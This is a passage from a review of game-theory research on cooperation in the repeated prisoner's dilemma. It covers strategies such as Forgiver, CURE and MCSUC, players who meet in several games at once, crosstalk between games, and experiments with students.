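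Generous players could spread only after tit-for-tat had displaced the defectors. In a long game without errors, a generous player with q = 1/3 earns 3 points a round against another generous player and 2/3 against a defector. A defector earns 7/3 against a generous player and 1 against another defector. Generous players therefore do better than defectors only if they make up more than a third of the population. Tit-for-tat players lose almost nothing to defectors in a long game, so even a small group of them can do better than defectors. Once the defectors are gone, errors give generous players the advantage over tit-for-tat. At an error rate of 1%, two generous players average 2.97 points each per round, while two tit-for-tat players average 2.25.

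But this sequence was rare. Sigmund said in *Forgiveness Math*, an article in Discover magazine, that he did not want to suggest generous cooperation was the usual outcome.

In a second set of simulations, Nowak and Sigmund let a wider range of probabilistic strategies mutate and compete. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993) reports the unexpected success of this strategy, which they called Pavlov. With a 1% error rate, two Pavlov players average 2.95 points a round, 0.70 more than two tit-for-tat players but slightly less than two generous tit-for-tat players.

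The way win-stay, lose-shift treats always-cooperators could explain why it might outlast generous tit-for-tat, since recovery from errors can't. In a generous tit-for-tat population, always-cooperators do about as well as everyone else, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then invade. Win-stay, lose-shift players exploit always-cooperators, who average only about 1.5 points a round against them and so can't spread.

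In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund found that the level of cooperation in populations of such simple strategies can keep swinging, sometimes chaotically. Adding generous tit-for-tat to the population greatly increased cooperation.

### Forgiver when players take turns

Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested Forgiver in the turn-taking game, where two Forgiver players quickly recover from a mistake. They considered all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two internal states can carry out. In their main example, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 3, each player moves 100 times, and 5% of moves go wrong. Two Forgiver players earn 174.8 points each, compared with 106.5 for two win-stay, lose-shift players and 104.5 for two tit-for-tat players. Forgiver's margin over tit-for-tat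 is 0.70 points per round.

The simulations started from random mixtures of the 26 strategies, and each strategy's share then grew or shrank according to its score. The population became cooperative in 77% of runs, with Forgiver making up 83% of the population in those runs. Grim trigger took over in 18% of runs, and always-defect took over in 5%.

A tit-for-tat player can enter a Forgiver population because it earns 178.1 points from a Forgiver player, slightly more than one Forgiver player earns from another. But tit-for-tat stays rare because its players do so badly against each other, and it ended up at 4% of the cooperative mixture. Unconditional cooperators can also enter, but a few win-stay, lose-shift players survive by exploiting them and keep their numbers down.

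Forgiver did better when cooperation brought a larger benefit. When the benefit was 2 instead of 3, only 33% of runs reached the mixture that Forgiver led, and grim trigger won 52%. At a benefit of 5, Forgiver's share of runs rose to 93%. More errors made the cooperative outcome less likely, even though forgiveness is meant to limit the damage from errors.

### Counting all past defections

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, propose a strategy called CURE. A player using CURE counts how often each side has defected since the game began and cooperates unless the partner's total exceeds its own by more than a tolerance Δ.

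When Δ = 1, a CURE player keeps cooperating if the partner defects once by mistake, which makes the difference 1. If the partner makes a second mistake, the difference becomes 2 and the CURE player defects. That defection brings the difference back to 1, so both players cooperate in the next round. A partner who always defects gets two rounds of cooperation and then no more, except by accident. A generous tit-for-tat player with q = 1/3 keeps cooperating with such a partner in a third of all rounds, and a Forgiver player does so in half.

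Li and colleagues derive a formula for how often two CURE players cooperate. The table compares its results with those for other strategies. Each figure is the long-run cooperation rate between two copies of the same strategy that move simultaneously.

| Strategy | 1% errors | 5% errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 97% | 86% | 76% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 97% | 88% | 79% |
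| CURE, Δ = 1 | 99% | 93% | 87% |

With a 1% error rate and the standard payoffs, two CURE players average 2.99 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. CURE is also guaranteed the same long-run payoff as any opponent, because if the opponent defects more often, CURE soon defects an equal number of times in return.

In the simulations of Li and colleagues, one agent in a thousand started with CURE and everyone else shared another strategy. At all three error rates in the table, CURE took over populations of always-defect, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and an extortionate strategy. To take over from win-stay, lose-shift, it needed to start with 49% of the population at a 1% error rate and 37% at a 10% error rate. CURE and win-stay, lose-shift players fail to coordinate after errors and end up in all four combinations of cooperation and defection equally often. CURE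 could not invade unconditional cooperators either, because they earn slightly more against a CURE player than another CURE player does.

When agents could choose between CURE and a broad set of memory-one strategies, CURE became the most common at the standard payoffs. When Li and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation above about 3.6 points, generous strategies became the most common instead, and from about 3.7 points win-stay, lose-shift did. Complete counting thus seems most useful when the reward for mutual cooperation is only moderate. CURE also explained people's moves in an experiment better than several classical strategies did. *A Successful Strategy for Multichannel Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Wang, Cao and colleagues, extends the idea to partners who play several games at once.

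### Learners that follow their own payoffs

Agents can also improve their strategies without copying one another. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, each of 2,500 agents has a reactive strategy (p, q) and calculates which small change to p and q would raise its average score against the whole population fastest. All agents then make their changes at the same time, each by an amount determined by its learning rate. This procedure, called gradient ascent, involves no foresight or concern for others.

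The agents play a donation game with b = 1 and c = 1/2. Strategies start out spread evenly over the possible values of p and q, and cooperation and defection each have at least a 0.1% chance on every move. In one version, every agent has a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, rates are spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average. Equal rates lead to constant defection, with payoffs near zero, while unequal rates lead to generous tit-for-tat, which earns nearly the maximum of half a point per round.

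Forgiveness collapses first in both versions. Only one agent in eight starts with a degree of reciprocity above c/b, the level above which its partners gain by cooperating, so every agent initially gains by lowering both p and q. Fast learners are soon defecting almost all the time, while slow learners have barely changed their strategies.

From then on, the slow learners face mostly defectors, so their response to defection affects their score in almost every round, but they rarely get to respond to cooperation. Against a population that has fully settled on defection, the pull on q is 999 times as strong as the pull on p. A slow learner that began with a high p therefore loses its forgiveness but keeps most of its reciprocity, which leaves it close to tit-for-tat. When all agents learn at the same speed, their forgiveness falls to zero while their average p is still higher than the mixed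 population's. However, none of them are as reciprocal as the most reciprocal agents in the mixed population.

Those few members matter because they respond mainly to each other. Wolfe and Plotkin's formula weights each partner's influence by 1/(1 − r1r2)², where r1 and r2 are the two degrees of reciprocity. For an agent with r1 = 0.9, this factor is about 28 for a partner with r2 = 0.9 and 1.2 for a partner with r2 = 0.1. Two strongly reciprocal agents can keep up long runs of cooperation, so a change in either one's behaviour has large effects on both. They push each other towards p = 1, and as they do, the others begin to benefit from moving the same way.

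Once partners are responsive enough, forgiveness becomes advantageous again and q rises. By step 5,800 all agents in the mixed population had reached the highest possible p, and their average q was 0.41. The average q then approached 1 − c/b = 1/2. When agents became slightly too forgiving, a few began to exploit this, the rest became less forgiving, and the swings in q gradually died down.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by switching the learning rates at the point where forgiveness had vanished. Populations that had started with unequal rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when all agents were switched to the same, sufficiently low rate. Populations that had started with equal rates still ended in defection after switching to unequal ones. Unequal rates therefore matter early on, when they preserve some reciprocity. Wolfe and Plotkin also disturbed populations that had settled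 on generous tit-for-tat. Those with unequal rates recovered in all 500 trials, while those with equal rates recovered in none of their 500.

Even with equal learning rates, small random changes to strategies led populations to something like generous tit-for-tat. These changes did not help isolated pairs. Of 1,000 pairs of such learners, 98.9% had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240. The model also gives every agent an exact calculation of what would raise its payoff against the entire population, which real learners would have to estimate from a few encounters.

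### Mutation and population size

In August 2026 Nowak published *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, which describes a model where agents come to cooperate by copying each other's strategies. Each generation, an agent typically plays a long repeated game with one random partner. It then usually compares its score with that of another random agent and may copy that agent's strategy, with a probability that rises with the difference in scores. Occasionally it mutates instead, adopting a new random strategy.

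Larger populations came much closer to the maximum payoff. In a donation game where the cost of cooperating was about 95% of the benefit and strategies remembered two rounds, populations of 100 achieved 54% of the maximum payoff, populations of 1,000 achieved 97%, and populations of 10,000 achieved 99%. Cooperation remained high at costs up to 99.7% of the benefit, even when strategies remembered only one round.

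Mutation helps cooperation in two ways. A defecting population keeps defecting until mutation introduces some tit-for-tat-like strategies, so more mutation shortens the wait. A cooperative population tends to break down when its members drift towards unconditional cooperation. In a large population, mutation slows that drift by steadily adding different strategies. In a population of 100, mutation only shortened the cooperative periods. Too much mutation overwhelmed selection at every population size.

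The two 2026 models give largely similar results. In both, tit-for-tat-like agents lead the shift from defection to cooperation, variety sustains cooperation, and outcomes are more predictable in large populations. The models differ in the benefit-to-cost ratios at which cooperation can survive. Wolfe and Plotkin found that at some ratios, no spread of learning rates could sustain it. Much of this difference probably arises because unequal learning rates can only preserve reciprocity that is present at the start, while mutation in the other model keeps creating it.

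Wolfe and Plotkin also contrast their learners with populations that copy successful strategies. In earlier models, such populations cycle endlessly between cooperation and defection. Nowak's results suggest that this contrast holds for small populations with rare mutation, and that large ones can cooperate nearly all the time. However, mutations in his model favour probabilities close to 0 or 1, which produces strategies such as tit-for-tat more often. When he drew all probabilities uniformly, the process became much less efficient.

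### Invasion in two steps

Several theorists have objected that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is safe from every sequence of invaders. In a population of tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes, playing a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an always-cooperator earns 2 points a round like everyone else, so always-cooperators can become common by chance. A defector earns 3 points a round from each always-cooperator and almost nothing from tit-for-tat players. Once always-cooperators exceed two-thirds of the population, defectors earn more than the residents and spread. Theorists call this an indirect invasion because always-cooperators have no advantage over tit-for-tat players but make it possible for defectors to spread.

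Errors can break such ties, but they do not remove the problem. In a CURE population, errors give unconditional cooperators a slight advantage. Zagorsky and colleagues acknowledge that their Forgiver mixture is stable partly because they considered only 26 strategies.

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* points out in reply that defection is just as vulnerable. In a population of defectors, a player that defects first and then copies its partner's last move behaves just like everyone else. If such players become common, a tit-for-tat newcomer and its partner take turns exploiting each other. The newcomer earns an average of 1 point a round, while the residents earn nothing from each other.

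The objection therefore rules out both permanent cooperation and permanent defection, so it is more useful to compare how long each lasts. In Nowak's simulations with 1,000 agents, cooperative periods could last around 50,000 generations, while at suitable mutation rates defection lasted only a few hundred.

### What a simulation can show

A simulation can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce cooperation, and sometimes which of them is responsible. Wolfe and Plotkin did this by switching learning rates, which was more convincing than comparing final outcomes would have been. But a winning strategy has only beaten the alternatives that the researchers included, under their payoffs, error rates and rules for change. Brembs (1996) reviewed the field in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* and concluded that changing any of the game's many parameters changes the outcome.

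The set of competing strategies can determine the outcome. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, found that a class of strategies they call ambiguous reciprocity, which most models leave out, undermines cooperation in repeated games. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), a strategy that reasons about its partner's mind outcompeted the existing simple strategies across a wider range of games and error rates.

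Most of these models also make it easy for reciprocity to arise, since a single mutation can turn a defector into a tit-for-tat player. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, instead evolved simulated robots controlled by neural networks. Reciprocity did not emerge, because it required a combination of many separate mutations. A language model may not face that obstacle, since it may have read about tit-for-tat before its first game, but only experiments with the model can show whether it plays that way.

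## Models of partners who meet in several games at once

So far, each pair of agents has shared a single repeated game, but many real partners deal with each other on several matters at once. Wang and colleagues give the example of Microsoft and OpenAI, which compete in some markets while Microsoft supplies computing infrastructure and OpenAI supplies language models. Theorists describe such a relationship as a multichannel game, in which the same two players play several repeated games, called channels, in parallel. A player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from all the channels.

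A player who meets the same partner in several games can treat the games separately, responding in each only to what happened there, or link them, in which case the player may also respond to a defection in one game by defecting in another. Apart from one study of food companies, the agents in this section are idealised players or members of simulated populations.

### How linking pools the incentives

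The idea comes from economists' work on collusion. Firms that compete in several of the same markets might keep prices high in all of them by threatening a price war in all of them. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out conditions under which such contact helps firms collude. This cooperation harms customers, but the firms face the same incentives as players in a prisoner's dilemma.

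In a high-benefit donation game, a player who cooperates gives up c = 1 point and the partner gains b = 5. In a low-benefit game, c is also 1 but b is 1.5. Players who keep the two games separate can sustain cooperation in each only if δ ≥ c/b, a threshold of 0.2 in the high-benefit game and 0.67 in the low-benefit game.

Suppose δ is 0.5 and the players use grim trigger. A player who defects in the low-benefit game saves 1 point now and loses 0.5 points in every later round. The discounted total of those losses is δ(b − c)/(1 − δ) = 0.5 points, so the player does better by defecting. Defecting in the high-benefit game also saves 1 point, but the discounted losses total 4 points, 3 more than are needed to deter defection.

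Now suppose that a defection in either game ends cooperation in both. The punishment is the same for one defection as for two, so a player who is going to defect should do so in both games. That saves 2 points and loses 4.5, and cooperating is better. The surplus in the high-benefit game has covered the shortfall in the low-benefit game. In general, the players can cooperate in both games if

c₁ + c₂ ≤ δ(b₁ + b₂ − c₁ − c₂)/(1 − δ),

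which simplifies to δ ≥ (c₁ + c₂)/(b₁ + b₂). In the example this is 2/6.5, or about 0.31. Between 0.31 and 0.67, the players can sustain full cooperation only by linking the games.

Linking can also reduce cooperation. At δ = 0.25, a player who defects in both linked games saves 2 points and loses only 1.5, so the threat no longer deters defection. Players who keep the games separate can still cooperate in the high-benefit game, where defecting saves 1 point and loses 1.33.

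### When pooling gains nothing

Two copies of the same game have a pooled threshold of 2c/2b, which equals the single-game threshold of c/b. The second copy doubles the punishment but also doubles what a player can save by defecting. Pooling helps only if one game has more punishment than it needs to sustain cooperation and another has too little.

This result assumes that payoffs add up. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, points out that taxes, managers' incentives and imperfect financial markets tend to make an extra unit of profit worth less to a firm when its profits are already high. Cheating in every market at once brings one very good period followed by many poor ones. Such a firm dislikes these swings, so contact in several markets makes it less tempted to cheat.

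Differences between the players also matter because each firm needs enough incentive of its own to cooperate, and a strong incentive for one firm cannot make up for a weak one for another. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021), in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, find that contact can raise prices most when each firm has the stronger incentive to collude in a different market. They applied their model to packaged hummus and instant coffee in Israel, where the same two firms lead both markets. Using 43 months of data, they estimated that prices could rise only slightly further if the firms linked the markets. One likely reason is that the firms' incentives did not differ across the two markets in this way.

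Eizenberg and colleagues call this a potential effect because firms may not collude even when the inequality holds. The competitive outcome remains an equilibrium, as in any repeated game.

### Linked strategies in simulated populations

In *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020) tested whether agents would discover linkage by themselves, which an equilibrium calculation does not show. They simulated populations of 50 agents, each playing two donation games with every other agent. An agent that cooperated gave up 1 point in either game, and its partner gained 5 points in one game and 3 in the other. All agents began as defectors. Strategies then spread by imitation, with occasional mutation.

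The agents used reactive strategies. An unlinked strategy has four probabilities of cooperating, two for each game. A linked strategy has eight, because in each game the agent can respond differently to each of the four combinations of the partner's moves across the two games. The table gives the average cooperation rates over 1,000 simulations.

| | Game with b = 5 | Game with b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
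| Unlinked strategies | 74.1% | 37.5% |
| Linked strategies | 87.2% | 64.4% |

Linking the games raised cooperation most in the low-benefit game, without reducing it in the high-benefit game. The agents typically evolved a linked form of generous tit-for-tat. They cooperated fully with a partner who had cooperated in both games, and became less cooperative in both if the partner had defected in either one.

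Linkage produces these results by increasing the number of strategies that can sustain cooperation. The pooled threshold for δ can't explain them. The simulated games never end, so players can sustain cooperation in each game even without linkage.

Suppose a player always cooperates after full cooperation, and cooperates with probability p₁ in the high-benefit game and p₂ in the low-benefit game after its partner has defected in either. By defecting, the partner saves 1 point per game but loses an average of 5(1 − p₁) + 3(1 − p₂) points in the next round. Without linkage, the loss in each game has to cover the saving in that game, so the player can forgive at most 80% of defections in the high-benefit game and 67% in the low-benefit game. With linkage, the total loss only has to cover the total saving. The player could then forgive every defection in the low-benefit game, provided it cooperated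 in the high-benefit game at most 80% of the time after the partner defected in one game and 60% after the partner defected in both.

When responses to defection are drawn at random, 53% of the unlinked strategies and 81% of the linked ones are safe from exploitation. For two identical games with b = 3, the figures are 44% and 69%. Linkage can therefore help agents find cooperation in identical games, even though it doesn't change the set of equilibrium outcomes.

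Cooperation was also harder to displace when the games were linked. Replacing a population that used a partner strategy took about 1,000 random mutants in the unlinked simulations and more than 18,000 in the linked ones. The successful mutants in the linked simulations were also more likely to be partner strategies themselves.

Donahue and colleagues found that linkage slightly reduced cooperation in coordination games, where players can reach full cooperation without repetition. Their results don't show that people link games. Experiments such as *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* address whether they do.

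### Cooperate if coordinated

Donahue and colleagues then let agents also consider their own last moves, with benefits set to 4 and 2 and a 1% error rate. Without linkage, agents mostly used something like win-stay, lose-shift in the high-benefit game and grim trigger in the low-benefit game. With linkage, the agents developed a strategy called "cooperate if coordinated", or CIC. A CIC player cooperates in every game if, in each game, both players made the same move in the last round, and otherwise defects in every game.

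Two CIC players recover from a mistake as quickly as two players using win-stay, lose-shift. If one player defects by mistake in one game, their moves in that game differ, so both defect in every game in the next round. Their moves then match, and both return to full cooperation.

Multichannel win-stay, lose-shift applies the usual rule to each game separately. In a game with no end, it is a subgame perfect equilibrium only if the benefit is at least twice the cost in every game. For CIC, only the sum of the benefits must be at least twice the sum of the costs. In the example with benefits of 5 and 1.5 and a cost of 1 in each game, win-stay, lose-shift does not meet its condition because 1.5 is less than 2, but CIC does because 6.5 is more than 4.

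If the game may end, a player who defects against CIC in both games saves 2 points but loses the 4.5 points from one round of mutual cooperation, if that round takes place. CIC therefore deters this only if δ, the probability of another round, is at least 2/4.5, or about 0.44. For linked grim trigger, the threshold is only about 0.31, because its punishment never stops.

The short punishment makes CIC easy to exploit. Against always-defect, a CIC player cooperates every other round. In the example, it averages −1 point a round, while the defector averages 3.25. Wang and colleagues paired CIC and multichannel win-stay, lose-shift with several exploitative strategies for a million rounds, at error rates of 1% and 10%. Both strategies scored well below always-defect, HardMajority (which bases its move on how often the opponent has defected overall) and an extortionate strategy.

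A defector that beats a CIC player still does worse than if it had cooperated, earning 3.25 points instead of 4.5. But these defeats hurt CIC players in a population with many defectors.

### Counting defections across all channels

To prevent such exploitation, Wang and colleagues propose a strategy called MCSUC, which extends the cumulative reciprocity of CURE to several channels. An MCSUC player keeps a single count, d, of how many more times the partner has defected than it has, over all channels and all past rounds. In a two-channel game it compares d with two thresholds, Δ₁ and Δ₂:

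- If d is at most Δ₁, the player cooperates in both channels.
- If d is above Δ₁ but at most Δ₂, the player defects in one channel and cooperates in the other. It chooses channel 1 for the defection with probability p and channel 2 with probability 1 − p.
- If d is above Δ₂, the player defects in both channels.

The paper's formal definition lists channel 1 in both halves of the middle rule, but the explanation of p that follows makes clear that the alternative is to defect in channel 2.

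The following run uses thresholds of 2 and 4, as in the paper's simulations, and p = 1. Channel 1 is the high-benefit game with b = 5, and channel 2 is the low-benefit game with b = 1.5. Player A uses MCSUC. Player B defects in both channels for four rounds and then cooperates. Each pair of letters gives the move in channel 1 and then the move in channel 2.

| Round | d before the round | A's moves | B's moves | A's points | B's points |
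|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | C, C | D, D | −2 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2 | C, C | D, D | −2 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 4 | D, C | D, D | −1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | D, D | D, D | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | D, D | C, C | 6.5 | −2 |
| 6 | 3 | D, C | C, C | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 2 | C, C | C, C | 4.5 | 4.5 |

B exploits A fully for two rounds and partly for a third. If B had kept defecting, A would have defected in both channels from round 4 onwards. Once B starts cooperating, A defects until the difference is back to 2, and then both cooperate. A tolerates the remaining difference, so B stays 5 points ahead permanently, but over a long game this lead has no effect on the averages. After six rounds B has 12 points, but it would have had 27 if both had cooperated throughout.

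Two MCSUC players cooperate in every round if neither makes mistakes. An approximate formula from Wang and colleagues gives a cooperation rate at these thresholds of 98.8% with a 1% error rate and 88% with a 10% error rate. The highest possible rates are 99% and 90%, because errors turn some intended cooperation into defection.

An MCSUC player soon starts defecting against always-defect, and both earn the same in the long run. An extortionate player does no better. If it never cooperates after a defection, both players defect once the MCSUC player stops tolerating its defections, and only errors interrupt this. Cooperation between an MCSUC player and one who plays tit-for-tat in each channel usually survives a mistake. The MCSUC player tolerates a mistaken defection by the tit-for-tat player, whereas another tit-for-tat player would defect in return and start a cycle of retaliation. A generous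 tit-for-tat player forgives only by chance, so two such players also lose some cooperation after mistakes.

In evolutionary simulations by Wang and colleagues, these differences were large enough for the new strategy to spread. Starting as one agent in a thousand, it took over populations of always-defect, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, HardMajority, an extortionate strategy and a generous zero-determinant strategy. It needed a larger starting share, though still below half, to take over against CIC, CURE and multichannel win-stay, lose-shift.

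Like CURE, MCSUC could not replace always-cooperate, because two MCSUC players occasionally retaliate against each other when errors accumulate. MCSUC and always-cooperate ended up coexisting. When the population also contained defectors, MCSUC almost eliminated them within 70 generations. Always-cooperators then increased until the two cooperative strategies reached a stable mixture.

### Never losing and earning the most

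Wang and colleagues prove that an MCSUC player with a suitable p never earns less than its opponent in the long run. The two sides defect equally often in total, but their payoffs can still differ if a defection is worth more in one game than in the other. In the example, each one-sided defection puts the defector 6 points ahead in the high-benefit game and 2.5 points ahead in the low-benefit game.

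An opponent might therefore defect only in the high-benefit game. If the MCSUC player sets p to 0, it retaliates in the low-benefit game, and the opponent averages 4 points a round while the player averages 0.5. If the player sets p to 1, it retaliates in the high-benefit game, and both average 0.5. To avoid losing, the player has to retaliate first in the game where T − S is larger.

This guarantee helps to sustain cooperation. In the example, two players can together average at most 9 points a round, which is their total from mutual cooperation. An opponent that never finishes ahead can therefore average at most 4.5, which it could also get by cooperating. So if there are no errors and the game never ends, two MCSUC players with such a p are in a Nash equilibrium. With errors, this holds only approximately.

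But the guarantee limits what the opponent earns and does little to determine what the player earns. A player who always defects also never loses a match. Against an opponent who always cooperates, an MCSUC player earns 4.5 points a round, although it could earn 6.5 by defecting.

An MCSUC player can outscore a CIC player and still score poorly. Suppose the players in the example have been cooperating and one of them slips. The CIC player defects as long as the moves in any channel differ, while the MCSUC player cooperates until it reaches its first threshold and then retaliates. When the CIC player is ready to cooperate again, the MCSUC player still has defections to retaliate for. With thresholds of 2 and 4 and p = 1, the pair repeats a four-round cycle until another slip breaks it. The MCSUC player averages about 1.1 points a round and the CIC player 0.25. Two CIC players would return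 to 4.5 points each after one round of punishment. This also suggests why a few MCSUC players could not take over a CIC population.

Theorists have also studied how far other strategies can control payoffs over several channels. Tit-for-tat is a zero-determinant strategy that equalises the two players' long-run payoffs. *Properties of zero-determinant strategies in multichannel games* (Ueda, 2025) proves that in symmetric games, a zero-determinant strategy can equalise total payoffs only if such a strategy exists in every channel separately. *Payoff Control in Multichannel Games* (Shi, Chu and colleagues, 2025) presents strategies that limit the opponent's total payoff over all channels, even if the opponent learns from its own rewards.

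### When the partners are not the same in every game

Linkage requires meeting the same partner in more than one game. Basak and Sengupta (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, varied how often this happened. Simulated agents played one donation game with their neighbours in one network and a second donation game with their neighbours in another. The benefits were again 5 and 3. Agents could link the games only with partners they had in both networks.

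As the networks overlapped more, cooperation between shared partners rose steadily, but cooperation across all partners fell before it rose. In networks where each agent had 20 neighbours per game, linking reduced overall cooperation unless about 70% of all connections existed in both games. One possible reason is that when shared partners are rare, an agent's behaviour towards them hardly affects its score, so selection does little to improve that behaviour.

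How much linkage helped also depended on the number of neighbours. When agents had the same four neighbours in both games, unlinked strategies already produced 94.8% cooperation in the high-benefit game and 80.6% in the low-benefit game. With more neighbours, unlinked agents cooperated less in the low-benefit game, and linkage helped more. But in large populations where everyone met everyone else, linkage often failed to keep cooperation high.

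### Crosstalk

Linkage is a deliberate response to what the same partner did elsewhere. Behaviour can also carry over unintentionally from a game with one partner to a game with another. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) call this crosstalk in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*. Suppose Bob plays separate games with Alice, who has just cooperated with him, and Charlie, who has just defected. If Bob confuses the two histories, he defects against Alice.

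In the model, each player remembers a planned next move for every partner. With probability γ, the player replaces its planned move for the current partner with the one that resulted from its most recent interaction with any partner. The replacement could represent a memory failure or a tendency to pass on the treatment one has received, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

Crosstalk lets defection spread among tit-for-tat players. When Bob wrongly defects against Alice, she retaliates against him, and through crosstalk she may also defect against someone else. Tit-for-tat players copy defections but never forgive them, and a player who always defects keeps adding new ones. In the simulations of Reiter and colleagues, a single defector eventually turned every tit-for-tat player into a defector, at any positive level of crosstalk and in every network they tried. Ordinary execution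 errors, by contrast, damage only the game in which they occur.

Forgiveness limits how far the harm from a defector spreads. Reiter and colleagues placed one defector in the middle of a five-by-five grid, with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.5. When the other 24 players used tit-for-tat, cooperation died out. When they forgave a third of defections, only the defector's neighbours had noticeably lower payoffs.

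But crosstalk also lowers the amount of forgiveness that is safe. Imagine a very large population in which everyone meets everyone else, with one defector among generous players who forgive with probability q. A generous player responds to the defector's own behaviour with probability 1 − γ, and then cooperates with probability q. With probability γ it acts on its last meeting with somebody else, who almost certainly cooperated. The defector therefore receives cooperation in a share (1 − γ)q + γ of its games. The generous players earn b − c, so they stay ahead only if

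q < 1 − c/[b(1 − γ)].

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit on q is 2/3 without crosstalk, 0.56 at γ = 0.25 and 1/3 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 2/3, any forgiveness is unsafe.

An intermediate level of forgiveness is therefore best. Without crosstalk, tit-for-tat gives the largest advantage over a lone defector. As crosstalk increases from zero, the most robust q first rises, because a little forgiveness can stop defection from spreading. It falls again when crosstalk is frequent, because the players can no longer stop the spread completely and denying cooperation to the defector becomes more important.

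Networks with few connections protect cooperation. Reiter and colleagues compared populations of 16 in which the cooperators forgave a third of defections. The cooperators earned more than the defector up to γ = 0.41 when everyone was connected to everyone else, and up to γ = 0.85 on a circle, where each player has two partners. With only two partners, a player's most recent partner is often also the current one, in which case confusing them does no harm.

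Cooperation followed the same pattern when players could change their strategies over time. At γ = 0.5 and a benefit of ten times the cost, generous strategies evolved on a circle and a square grid but not in a fully connected population. Crosstalk also made extortion more stable. In the usual model, a newcomer among extortionate players does best by always cooperating. With enough crosstalk, it does best by being extortionate too, because the others respond less reliably to how it treats them.

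Crosstalk did have one benefit in the model. When no defector was present, forgiving players returned to cooperation faster after a single mistake. Frequent crosstalk makes players update their intended moves more often, and each update favours cooperation, because these players always return cooperation and sometimes forgive defection.

### Adding what others report

Agents can also respond to how a partner treats third parties, which is called indirect reciprocity. *A Unified Model of Direct and Indirect Reciprocity in Multichannel Games* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) combines it with direct reciprocity over two channels. A player may cooperate in one channel and defect in the other, so the model adds a neutral reputation to the usual "good" and "bad".

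A player in this model cooperates in both games with a good partner, in only one with a neutral partner, and in neither with a bad partner. It then updates the partner's reputation based on what the partner did. Players who rely on direct reciprocity consider only their own interactions with the partner, while those who rely on indirect reciprocity also consider the partner's interactions with others, which they sometimes misperceive.

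If cooperation costs c in both games, players who use only their own experience can sustain full cooperation when δ ≥ 2c/(b₁ + b₂), where δ is the chance that a particular pair meets again. This matches the pooled threshold from the multimarket argument. In a large population, δ can be very low. If 50 players are paired at random and each interaction has a 99% chance of being followed by another somewhere in the population, a given pair has only a 7.5% chance of meeting again.

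Third-party information can make up for this. In one example with 50 players, Shi and colleagues use benefits of 2 and 1.2 and a cost of 1. Full cooperation through direct reciprocity requires δ to be at least 0.625. If players rely on indirect reciprocity and misperceive 10% of what they observe, the threshold is only 0.066, so the 7.5% chance is high enough. This advantage disappears at an error rate of about 19%, where the two thresholds are equal. With slightly more errors, indirect reciprocity cannot sustain full cooperation at any δ.

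If a mixture of direct and indirect reciprocity can sustain full cooperation, then at least one of them can do so alone. In simulations where agents could choose how much third-party information to use, they relied mainly on their own experience when interactions were many and errors common, and mainly on third parties when interactions were fewer and errors rare. They used both when interactions were few and errors common.

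Players who cannot sustain cooperation in both games may still sustain it in one. They can treat a neutral reputation as normal and cooperate with neutral partners mostly in the high-benefit game. Shi and colleagues show that this partial cooperation can survive when δ is too low for full cooperation. In their example, players who choose the high-benefit game 90% of the time can sustain partial cooperation once δ reaches about 0.52.

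## Experiments with people who play two games at once

In many simulations with shared partners, agents learned to link their games and cooperated more as a result. People also link games when they play both with the same partner, but they have generally not cooperated more on average. Most participants in these experiments were students playing for money.

### One game compared with two

For *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025), Charlotte Rossetti, Oliver Hauser and Christian Hilbe recruited 316 students at the University of Exeter. A player could give up 2 points so that the partner received 4 in the high-benefit game or 3 in the low-benefit game. A control group played only one of the games. The other students played both at once, either with one partner or with a different partner in each. Everyone played at least 20 rounds, after which each further round had a 50% chance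 of taking place. The table gives the average cooperation rates over the first 20 rounds.

| | High-benefit game | Low-benefit game |
|---|---|---|
| One game only | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| Two games, same partner | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| Two games, different partners | 62.4% | 52.2% |

Students who played two games at once cooperated less in each game than the control group, and having one partner or two made little difference. In the high-benefit game, the gap is statistically significant whether students had the same partner or different partners. The low-benefit results are less clear because the paper calls only the same-partner gap significant but reports p-values of 0.056 for the same partner and 0.007 for different partners.

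Students who played both games with one partner responded in each game to what the partner had done in both. In the high-benefit game, their estimated cooperation rate from a regression was 90.5% if the partner had just cooperated in both games and 64.8% if the partner had cooperated only in that one. In the low-benefit game, the corresponding rates were about 88% and 45%. Students with a different partner in each game mostly treated the games separately. In the high-benefit game, their rate was 85.8% if both partners had just cooperated and 84.2% if only the partner in that game had, so a defection by one partner barely changed how they treated the other.

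Retaliation can't explain the whole gap between these players and the control group, because the gap was already there in the first round, when nobody had anything to retaliate for. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that people may see playing two games as a different kind of task from playing one.

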